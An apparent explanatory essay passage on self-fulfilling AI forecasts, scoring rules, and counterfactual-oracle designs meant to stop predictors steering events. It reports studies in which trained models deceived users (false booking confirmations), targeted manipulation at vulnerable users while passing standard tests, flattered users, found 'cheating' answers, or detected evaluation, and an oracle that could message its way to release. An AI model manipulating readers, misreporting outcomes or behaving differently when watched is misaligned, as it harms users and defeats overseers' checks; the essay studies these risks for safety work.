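van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw a helpful model because its performance had declined. They suggest that this casts new light on a 2021 evaluation of a widely used model for detecting sepsis. A low AUC may mean that a model transfers badly to new hospitals, or that staff have been acting on its alerts, and the AUC alone cannot distinguish the two.

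Training on such a record would be worse than misreading it. It would treat each successful warning as a large error and favour forecasts just low enough for the nurses to stay at home, much like the epidemic forecast of exactly 0.5 that allowed an outbreak.

### A more predictable world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use large language models as predictors of the world. It considers a very capable predictor that takes its own influence into account. Because accuracy scores favour certainty, such a predictor has an incentive to choose answers that lead to outcomes that little else could change. In the paper's example, a model forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. It could predict a decline, which would lead them to sell and make prices fall.

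The researchers worry more that highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since living people, for example, are harder to predict than dead ones.

The radiotherapy figures show this on a small scale. Suppose the centre lowers its treatment threshold from 50 to 30 per cent. Two different forecasts would now be accurate for patients with fast-growing tumours. If the model forecasts 40 per cent survival, they receive treatment and 40 per cent survive. If it forecasts 20 per cent, they go untreated and 20 per cent survive. The expected quadratic score is 0.52 for the first forecast and 0.68 for the second, so the score favours the forecast that leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients.

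Some predictable outcomes are good. If radiotherapy raised survival to 90 per cent, the forecast that led to treatment would score 0.82, and the predictor would get its highest score by getting the patients treated. Whether the highest-scoring forecast is also the best one for patients therefore depends on how well the treatment works.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that refusing to carry out plans that are forecast to end badly would only restrict the predictor to futures that look good to the people reading the forecasts. The predictor would then have an incentive to search for predictable futures that merely seem attractive. They doubt that people can judge distant and unfamiliar futures well. They do not assume that trained models will generally try to maximise accuracy, but they consider this plausible, and dangerous if it happens.

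Rewarding calibration alone, with no credit for certainty, would not select good outcomes either. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. If depositors make every announced risk come true, a predictor that gives every bank a 50 per cent risk of a run is perfectly calibrated, and half of the banks suffer runs. Announcing zero risk for every bank would be just as well calibrated, and there would be no runs.

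### Making later questions easier

The predictor described so far treats each question separately. Hubinger and colleagues call a predictor myopic if it makes each answer the best possible prediction, without using early answers to make later questions easier to predict. A predictor that maximized its total score could choose a less accurate answer if that improved its score on later questions.

In the newspaper example, forecasts of a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent risk of a run are equally accurate and earn the same expected score, 0.82. Suppose a run in January would close the bank permanently, and the newspaper asks again in February. A closed bank can't suffer another run, so the predictor could then answer "no run" with certainty and score 1. Its expected score for February is therefore 0.98 after a January forecast of 90 per cent, compared with 0.84 after a forecast of 10 per cent.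 Over twelve monthly questions, the predictor earns an expected total of about 11.7 if it starts with 90 per cent and then announces 10 per cent for as long as the bank survives, compared with 10.7 if it announces 10 per cent throughout.

The predictor ruins the bank even though every forecast it publishes is accurate. An auditor who checked each answer separately would find nothing wrong, because the reason for the January answer is its effect on later scores.

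Hubinger and colleagues mention that a predictor might also influence which questions people ask it, or how many. The risk is greater when each answer becomes part of the next question, as it does when users have a system work through a long task in steps. These problems arise only if the system gives up something now for a better score later, or cannot tell which step it is on.

### How far predictions move people

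These examples assume that readers react strongly. Experiments show that people react to AI predictions, but few experiments measure the reaction function.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants. Most participants chose between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only Box B. They read in the instructions that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if the system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and was otherwise empty.

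Nothing the participant did could change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid one dollar more. The task is a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about whether to treat your own choice as evidence of what a predictor has foreseen. Participants chose without seeing the prediction, which was not a real one because the experimenters had fixed it in advance.

| Study | Participants | Who supposedly made the prediction | Share giving up the sure gain |
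| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: boxes | 200 | AI | 41.0% |
| | | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| 2: boxes | 601 | AI, no conversation | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a conversation | 42.0% |
| | | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 3: imagined situations | 303 | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |
| | | Nobody | 10.6% |

Naito and Shirado combined the first two studies and estimate that the AI label multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). About 43 per cent of participants in the AI conditions gave up the dollar. This reduced average earnings by 10.7 per cent if Box B was always full and by 42.9 per cent if it was always empty.

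A conversation with a chatbot made no detectable difference, even though the researchers had instructed the chatbot to end by claiming to know what the participant would do next. In the third study, where participants imagined situations such as a job search, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. The influence therefore seems to come from people's belief that their choices can be foreseen, whether by an expert or a machine.

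That belief does not fully explain the choices. Participants in the second study's AI conditions thought, on average, that the system would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction should take only Box B if they expect an accuracy above two thirds, so the average belief was too low to justify that choice. Participants who took one box and those who took both also had similar beliefs about the system's accuracy.

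In the fourth study, 201 participants made the choice five times and saw the prediction and their payoff after each round. The AI always predicted one box for one group, whose choices stayed stable. It always predicted both boxes for the other group. The share of that group taking only Box B declined but was still 30.6 per cent in the final round, compared with 15.3 per cent in the second study's random condition.

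The evidence is weaker than Naito and Shirado suggest when they describe this as an effect that survived five consecutive failed predictions. The 30.6 per cent is a share of the whole group, and for the other 69.4 per cent the final prediction was correct. Participants had also seen only four results when they made their last choice. The comparison group comes from a different study, in which people chose once.

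Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent although its predictions never changed. The researchers interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Participants may also have moved towards the predicted choice for a simpler reason, since those who kept finding Box B empty had good cause to take the dollar in Box A. Either way, someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the system was getting better at prediction.

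People can also react to the absence of a prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared the treatment decisions of 259 clinicians who worked alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from relying on incorrect ones but increased false negatives (missed cases). Designers therefore cannot assume that people who are shown no prediction will decide as they would have without the AI.

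Evidence from public forecasts is more mixed. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Each market was created by a user asking whether they would achieve a personal goal, such as going to the gym three times that week. These users could see the price and largely controlled the outcome, so their markets are a natural place to look for self-fulfilling forecasts. The outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with a gap of 0.9 points for external events. Confident forecasts were therefore not enough to bring about the outcomes. They may still have helped a little, but the study could not test this because it had no comparison group whose market price stayed hidden.

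There is a longer dispute about whether election forecasts reduce turnout. *Projecting confidence* reported experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and reduced turnout. Pew Research Center describes one of them, which had 1,171 respondents from a non-random online panel, and notes that not all studies find higher turnout when the outcome is uncertain. The election forecaster Nate Silver rejected the paper's conclusion. In a response reproduced in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), he argued that the paper's experiment showed people becoming underconfident when they saw such forecasts.

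It is hard to tell from real markets and elections whether a forecast influenced the outcome, because the forecast usually appears alongside the news that prompted it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on the political effects of prediction markets, finds the strongest evidence of self-fulfilling forecasts in finance, where people respond quickly and observably. It argues that to isolate the effect of a prediction market's price, researchers need events that change only the price, or statistical methods that the literature does not yet offer.

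### When readers act well on true information

A defender of accuracy scores might reply that influence is the purpose of forecasting. Perdomo calls it "a feature, not a bug", since hospitals predict disease to cure it. If an answer is true and its readers respond sensibly, perhaps the designers have no reason to object.

This is right in some important cases. Suppose a patient with a fast-growing tumour learns that her chance of surviving six months is 40 per cent with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. She makes the decision and lives with the result, and the figures cover both of her options. The forecast influences her, and she is better off for it. The nurses who acted on the readmission warning also did what the hospital wanted, and the only fault was in how the warning was scored.

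The doctors at the medical centre also acted sensibly, and the figure they used was true when they received it. But it described survival under the old policy. To know how much difference the treatment made, they needed a separate forecast for each decision. Their patients, who did not read the forecast, bore the consequences.

Accurate information can also lead sensible people to a result that none of them wants. In the share-price example, Hubinger and colleagues observe that everyone may prefer the price to rise, yet anyone who learns that it will fall is better off selling. Depositors in a bank run are in the same position. The newspaper cannot justify announcing a 90 per cent risk of a run by saying that the figure is true, because 10 per cent would have been just as true if it had announced that instead.

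## How a trained system could come to use its influence

Oesterheld and colleagues worked out which forecast gets the best expected score when readers react to it, but a system trained on that score may never learn to make that forecast. Similarly, a chess program could win more games by bribing its opponents, but the way programmers build chess programs doesn't lead them to try this. Researchers disagree about whether the way predictors are trained would lead them to use their influence on readers to improve their scores.

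*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It calls the incentive revealed if the system would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. In the bank example, the incentive to announce that a run is certain is present, and the dispute is about what would reveal it.

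### Why ordinary training may ignore influence

Predictors are usually trained by supervised learning. Developers show the system a question, compare its answer with the recorded outcome, and calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust the system's parameters to reduce the error. If the error is (p − y)², where p is the system's answer and y is the recorded outcome (1 or 0), its slope with respect to p is 2(p − y). This calculation treats y as fixed, which is correct for past data. A system trained only on settled questions can't reduce its error by influencing outcomes, so training doesn't directly reward influence.

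The argument also partly holds if the newspaper trains its predictor on what happens after each announcement. The average slope is then 2(p − f(p)), which moves the forecast towards the actual probability of a run but leaves out any gain in score from changing that probability. If the predictor starts by announcing that a run is certain, small corrections therefore lower its forecast to 0.9. It stops there because the forecast is accurate, even though announcing certainty would score better.

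*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example in which training and deliberate optimisation can lead to different results. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it, so no forecast is correct. Gradient descent never settles, because a forecast above 70 per cent brings extra care and turns out too high, while a forecast of 70 per cent or less brings none and turns out too low. If the corrections are small, the forecast hovers around 70 per cent, which requires that about 70 per cent of these patients die on average. A predictor that deliberately chooses the best-scoring forecast announces exactly 70 per cent every time, so none of these patients get extra care and 90 per cent of them die.

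A predictor can push events in one direction without any incentive to. Suppose a newspaper's AI announces either "run" or "no run" on a bank, choosing at random in proportion to how often each has happened. Announcing "run" always causes a run, and announcing "no run" prevents one 99 per cent of the time. If the AI announces "run" half the time, runs happen 50.5 per cent of the time. The AI then announces "run" slightly more often, which causes more runs, and this continues until it always announces "run". The AI does this only by matching past frequencies, without representing its own influence.

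Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatises the disagreement. An intern at a company with a powerful prediction machine worries that the machine may have to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs closer to past observations, so it may circle or wander without ever finding a self-fulfilling prediction. An economist compares the machine's inner workings to a prediction market, where traders profit by knowing what others do not. A part of the machine that could influence events might then gain most by causing surprises, whereas the usual worry is that the machine would make the world more predictable. Demski later said that he was not confident in any character's view, and that the ending was meant partly to suggest that nobody had got it right.

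### Search over possible answers

Hudson lists four ways a system could come to exploit its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to: search, selection pressures other than gradient descent, generalisation from historical data, and training that does not use gradients.

A model that searches considers several possible answers, estimates how each would score and gives the best one. Programmers may build in this search, or a network may learn to do something similar because it helps with hard questions. If the estimates include how readers would react to each answer, the best-scoring answer in the bank example will be that a run is certain. This could happen even if the model learned to search entirely on past data. If the estimates treat the outcome as unaffected by the answer, the same search returns the model's honest belief.

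One objection is that a model that searches over candidate answers needs a good forecaster inside it to evaluate them, so an engineer could use that forecaster's prediction directly and skip the search. This is a good reason not to build search into a system that outputs a single probability. The objection is weaker for long answers, such as a report on a bank's prospects, where comparing several drafts is an obvious way to improve quality. It also does not apply to search that a network learns without anyone designing it.

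### Selection among trained systems

Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when developers add selection to ordinary training. They built two very simple "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on code. In both, the learner can accept a lower score now to make its future data easier and score better later. A learner that does this fails the test, because the designers want it to consider only the present.

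In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers that are each zero on average. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces the error in the next.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

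| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The learner's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating here corresponds to the forecaster closing a bank in January to make February's question easy.

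Under ordinary training, the learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst fifth. The method also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, especially when replacement was frequent, even though the score each learner was meant to maximise had not changed.

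Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that selection can depend on performance over a longer period than a single training update, which favours learners that invest in later rounds. The second could explain why failures also occurred when selection followed every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already benefiting from that earlier cooperation when selection takes place.

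That correlation can cause failure even without a population. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. In those three runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Developers therefore can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour just by setting the algorithm to count only immediate reward.

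The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner through different copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next round easier leaves that benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some cases.

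The remedy did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Across 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than plain training, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users sooner. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than plain training only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level it caused less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the opportunity to influence users.

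These were tiny learners in environments that the researchers had designed to reward influence, so the results show that selection can reveal an incentive but are little evidence of how often it does. Hudson cites the 2020 paper as an example of selection pressure and also lists economic competition. For example, many towns might each have a bank and a newspaper with its own predictor. If the newspapers all switch to the predictor with the best record, one that predicts bank runs with certainty will beat one that predicts them with 90 per cent probability, even if no gradient passes through the depositors' reaction.

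### What past data cannot settle

Training a predictor only on historical data does not determine what it will do once people read its answers. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data contain no cases where the system's own answer affected the outcome. Systems that fit the data equally well may therefore behave differently in use. They call a system consequence-blind if it ignores its answer's effects when choosing the answer, and consequence-aware if it takes those effects into account.

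Suppose several systems learn from the same century of bank records and would all assign a 20 per cent risk to a bank if nobody published a forecast. Once the newspaper asks for a public forecast, they could diverge:

| What the system learned to give | Announced risk of a run | Risk after the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk if nobody hears the answer | 0.2 | 0.158 |
| A risk that stays correct once published | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | The same as announced |
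| The answer with the best quadratic score | 1 | 0.946 |

All of them would give identical forecasts on the historical records, so neither the training loss nor a test on withheld records could distinguish them.

One argument that training would favour consequence-blindness is that a model would have to learn from observations that it exists and that people act on its answers, just as people had to learn how brains work. Even a model that has learned about AI forecasters could represent them as ordinary objects in the world, with no special connection to the answer it is computing.

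The opposing argument starts from the pressure towards simple solutions. A model that predicts a world full of AI forecasts needs some way to predict what the forecasters will say. It already has machinery for producing such answers, and reusing it is simpler than storing a second copy. The model might then treat its own answer and the forecaster's as the same thing. But reusing machinery is not quite the same as the model recognising the forecaster as itself. And if the training data contain nothing about the model, it doesn't need a second copy, so reuse would not make it simpler.

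Rubi and Johannes consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to make training favour it. Later researchers have proposed training designs to do this. Rubi and Johannes also think it at least plausible that many training procedures would produce a predictor that considers each question separately. However, supposedly short-sighted learners failed in Krueger and colleagues' tests, which is a reason to check.

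Consequence-blindness may not prevent self-fulfilling answers either. A capable predictor could model the forecaster that people consult without realising that it is itself that forecaster. To predict the forecaster's answer, it would have to model the forecaster predicting itself, and so on. If this reasoning settles on an answer, that answer may be self-fulfilling. Rubi and Johannes find this worrying because nobody knows which answer it would be, but they think it could be safer than a system that chooses among such answers to achieve a goal.

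### Training by trial and error

The remaining route Hudson describes is training without gradients. Developers could, for example, make random changes to a predictor and keep those that raise its score on live questions. Because only the score matters, this procedure would keep a change that raised the score by making the forecasts more influential, just as it would keep one that raised it by making them better informed.

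Reinforcement learning can have the same effect even though it usually does use gradients. The system tries different answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score arrives after readers have reacted, it includes the benefit of their reaction. With the same scoring rule and depositors, supervised training would lower the newspaper's forecast from 1 towards 0.9, as described above, but reinforcement learning that tried both announcements would find that 1 scores better on average and would move the forecast back up towards 1.

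A trained system would need a lot of data to learn to use its influence. The average scores for the two kinds of forecast differ by only 0.072, and individual scores vary so much that it would take more than 300 forecasts of each kind to see the difference clearly. A question that comes up once provides few examples, but a service that issues similar forecasts every day could collect enough. The claim that no gradient passes through a forecast's influence therefore holds for supervised learning and for settled questions, but not for reinforcement learning on live questions whose answers people read.

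Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, includes an experiment in which the experimenter deliberately let the gradient pass through the forecast's effect. A small network predicted what would follow from each of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. The network became more accurate about the chosen action, but its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. It was steering the decision-maker towards actions whose results were easy to predict. The decision-maker's benefit stopped growing at about the point where the two measures of accuracy diverged.

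The problem reinforced itself. The worse the network's prediction for an action, the more it gained by ensuring that the decision-maker avoided that action, which also reduced the pressure to correct the prediction. When Hudson later removed the gradient's path through the decision, the steering declined, although training predictors in competition with each other reduced it further. The experiment shows what happens once training rewards influence, but not how likely training is to do so by accident.

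### When the reader's approval is the score

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A system trained this way can score better by influencing the person who rates it, without changing any event in the outside world. If depositors rated the newspaper's forecasts on the day they read them, a soothing forecast could get high ratings whatever later happened to the bank.

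Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on conversations that the simulated users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a travel-booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error.

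One set of conversations studied by Williams and colleagues comes close to the problem of a forecaster that changes events. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided what to do. The researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. The model learned to raise its score by leaving out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this arrangement was unrealistic.

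The researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, even when they made up only 2 per cent of users. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so a developer who relied on average results would have missed the problem.

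Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, though it improved the model's results on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking by raising doubts about the trip, which is harder to detect than a false confirmation.

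The users were simulated, so the study does not establish how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others from the same year in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead them about factual and coding questions, where the stakes were lower. Williams and colleagues also tried to test the prediction, which they trace partly to Krueger and colleagues, that manipulation would get worse if training rewarded results over longer periods. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce a significant increase in manipulation.

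Commercial training has since produced a milder problem of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said several changes had probably combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is evidence that training on approval can push a widely used model towards pleasing people, but not evidence of the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced.

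### Models trained on forecasting questions

Forecasting models trained on real outcomes have a better safeguard than models trained on approval, since flattering a reader does not change who won an election. Models trained on settled questions, such as those in *AlphaBet* and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, could still come to use influence after deployment because of how their training generalises. *FutureWorld* trains on live questions, so in principle its models could also learn to use influence by trial and error, if readers react to the forecasts strongly enough to affect the scores.

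Neither Hudson's work nor that of Williams and colleagues shows a language model steering events to make its own forecasts come true. Hudson's network was not a language model, and the experimenter built the reward for influence into its training. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did change what simulated people did, but they did so to get better ratings.

A good forecasting record cannot rule out such steering. To test for it, an experimenter would have to adapt the randomised trials proposed for medical models, hiding the forecasts from some groups of readers and comparing how often the predicted events happened with and without them. If the gap between the groups widened during training, in the direction that raised the model's score, that would be evidence that the model was learning to use its influence.

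## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Hiding forecasts from some readers would show whether a predictor steers events. Armstrong and O'Rourke would also hide answers during training, so that steering can't raise the predictor's score. Their design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a score only for answers that nobody reads. People read most of its answers, but those earn zero whether they are right or wrong.

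### A random erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the predictor. In their model it is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one message it could write would get it released, which would earn it the highest possible reward. Switching it off and destroying every answer unread would remove the temptation, but it would also remove any reason to answer usefully. The counterfactual oracle avoids this with a random event E, called an erasure:

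1. A person asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the predictor gives an answer o.
2. A random draw, which the predictor cannot influence, decides whether E happens. The probability of E is small.
3. If E does not happen, the predictor receives zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the predictor a score S(F, o).

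The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward equals the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. The predictor cannot change the probability, so its best answer is the one with the highest expected score in the erased cases. In those cases nobody reads o, so F cannot depend on o. This restores the condition that proper scoring rules need, which is that the outcome's probabilities stay fixed while the forecaster varies its report.

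For a quantity such as a profit, Armstrong and O'Rourke use scores of the form

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

where g is a strictly convex function and g′ is its slope. Let m be the expected value of F given an erasure. The expected score is then g(o) + (m − o)g′(o). This has the same form as the proper scoring rules described earlier, so it is highest when o = m, where it equals g(m). The best answer is E(F | E), where the first E means "expected value" and the second is the erasure. In words, it is the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. With g(o) = o², the score equals F² minus the squared error, and the predictor has no influence over F² in an erasure.

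In the bank example, suppose again that the risk of a run is 20 per cent if the newspaper publishes nothing. Under the quadratic score, an unread forecast of 0.2 scores 0.68 on average, while an unread forecast that a run is certain scores −0.6. The predictor now does best by announcing 0.2, whereas before it did best by announcing that a run was certain.

One erasure can cover many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores for all the answers and multiply the total by I_E, so that people read either every answer or none. They also let the predictor choose which value to assign a probability to. When asked for the most likely value of X and its probability, the predictor names a value x and a number o, and the automatic system scores o against whether X turned out to be x. The best o is the true probability of x given an erasure, and the expected score is then g(o). If g is an increasing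 function, the predictor maximizes its expected score by naming the value with the highest probability.

### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 neurons) that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If investors and customers read it, the company makes 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit.

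Company 20 makes 6 if nobody reads the prediction. If the network announces 6, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An announcement p would stay correct after publication only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

The network learned only from erasures. Its error on unread answers fell to zero, but its error on read answers did not, because it kept predicting the unread profit even when people read the answer. Once it has learned the unread profits exactly, each published figure is too low by 30 per cent of the unread profit. If people ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error on read answers stays at about 19 however long training lasts.

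The experiment clarifies what the answers mean, but it is a weak test of safety because the network never received feedback from a round in which it could influence anything, and no message would have earned it extra reward.

### Two copies of the world

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to explain why the incentive to steer disappears. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward, and an arrow for a causal influence. In the ordinary loop, one arrow runs from the predictor's answer to the state of the world and another from there to the reward, so the predictor can raise its reward by changing the world.

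Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle with a "twin network", which contains an actual world where people read the answer and a counterfactual world where nobody does. The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the counterfactual world. No path runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the actual world.

Nobody can observe both worlds for the same question. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a training procedure that uses a coin toss to decide which of them happens:

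| Coin | Who reads the answer | Can the answer affect the outcome? | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | The person who asked | Yes | Always zero |
| Tails | Nobody | No | Depends on accuracy |

Leaving out the arrow from the answer to the outcome assumes that the answer doesn't affect the outcome. People can make this assumption false, for example by looking at the erased answers and trading on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee also depends on an automatic scoring system that the predictor cannot manipulate.

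### Predicting the next observation

Armstrong later showed that the design does not need a reward. In his simplified version, the predictor receives a sequence of past observations and predictions and predicts the next observation. After an erasure, a special marker goes into the sequence. The predictor always gives the forecast that would be best if that marker came next. This definition is not circular as long as the choice of forecast does not change the probabilities of the next observation when the marker is present. A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to define, because the right forecast depends on the forecast the predictor gives.

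In this version, the predictor can also estimate how much publication matters by comparing its forecasts of the next observation with and without the marker. But the forecast without the marker has all the usual problems of self-fulfilling answers, so it is safer to use it as a warning sign than to publish it.

Armstrong also ran a simulation in which steering was possible. A predictor announced a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome varied around an average that depended on the announcement. He placed a "cheating" answer near 2.5. This answer represented tricking the readers or tampering with the test, and it produced a perfect score. A learner that tried 101 possible announcements found the cheating answer and kept giving it. A simpler learner, which announced the average of all past outcomes, settled on the self-fulfilling answer 4 in 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs and got stuck at the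 lower limit, −5, in the rest.

The counterfactual learner also announced an average, but only of the outcomes that followed an erasure. Erasures happened in one round in ten and replaced the announcement with 0, which led to an average outcome of 1. The learner quickly settled on 1. The cheating answer could not improve its score, because that answer works only when people see it. When people read the announcement of 1, the average outcome was 2. Designers also have to decide what readers see in place of an erased answer, since publishing a 0 would itself affect the outcome for many questions.

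### Erasing answers only inside a model

Actually erasing answers wastes them, but Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a version in which people can read every answer. The system learns a model of how the real world works, then builds a second, deliberately altered model that he calls the planning world. It works out which action would score best in the planning world and takes that action in the real world.

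A counterfactual oracle acts by displaying text on a screen. In the planning world, people see a blank screen whatever text the system chooses. The system scores each possible text as a prediction of what happens to those people, then shows its real users the one with the highest score.

The system has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but its records may contain no such cases. Holtman observes that real erasures supply them. As a substitute, he suggests using records of times when people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the current one. For example, the newspaper's predictor could use weeks when the newspaper published a forecast for another bank to learn how depositors behave without a forecast for their own.

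That substitute works only if people who ask and get no answer behave like people who never asked, and they may not. If a newspaper has published a figure for the same bank every Monday for years, a Monday without one may frighten depositors more than a forecast of 20 per cent would. Clinicians in the trial described earlier missed more cases when an AI withheld some of its predictions. The unread baseline is therefore a prediction only about people who asked and got no answer.

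### What the design demands of its users

Someone has to be able to score the erased answers without reading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, doctors test that treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Users therefore have to specify each question carefully in advance, including where the outcome data will come from. This works for share prices and hospital readmissions, but a question such as whether a city's transport plan is wise has no outcome that a machine can look up.

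This method also withholds some answers from the people who need them. In the earlier readmission example, nurses who act on a warning cut a patient's chance of returning to hospital from 80 to 20 per cent. If the hospital hides the warnings for ten high-risk patients, it should expect six more readmissions among them. A lower erasure rate reduces this harm but slows learning. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes 30,000 questions to get 300 scored answers.

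Training examples are much easier to get from settled questions, and the predictor cannot influence those outcomes either. But as Rubi and Johannes pointed out, these examples do not determine how a system will behave once people read its answers. Live questions with random erasures are better in this respect because the predictor has to answer before the draw, so it cannot give an honest answer when nobody will read it and a manipulative one when somebody will. A system that announced 0.1 or 1 for the bank would get a lower score in the erased weeks than one that announced 0.2.

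This advantage disappears if the predictor can tell in advance which answers people will read. Those answers score zero whatever they contain, so training would do nothing to discourage manipulation in them. This is a practical concern because current AI systems can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, according to research cited in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). If a company erased only the answers to questions from a special test set, its predictor could use the questions to tell which answers would be read. It is safest to make the draw after the predictor has answered, as Armstrong and O'Rourke describe.

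The predictor must also treat each question separately. Random erasure removes the reward for influencing the current question, but an answer that people read today can still affect a question that the automatic system scores next month. In the earlier example of monthly forecasts, a run in January closed the bank and made every later question easy. A false alarm in January lowers the predictor's score only if nobody reads that answer. If the newspaper erases one answer in a hundred, a predictor that maximised its total score for the year would do slightly better by announcing in January that a run was certain than by answering honestly every month.

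### When several predictors answer the same question

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second predictor whenever the first one's answer is erased. If the newspaper does this, the first predictor's best answer is the value to expect when readers see the second one's forecast, but the newspaper wanted to know what would happen if readers saw neither forecast. Holtman notes that his version has the same weakness if the people in the planning world turn to another oracle when they see a blank screen.

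The problem can also arise when everybody follows the rule. Suppose two investment firms independently build counterfactual oracles, and each erases 1 per cent of its own predictor's answers. When one firm erases an answer, the other firm's forecast still reaches the market 99 times out of 100. Each predictor then learns from outcomes that the other has influenced.

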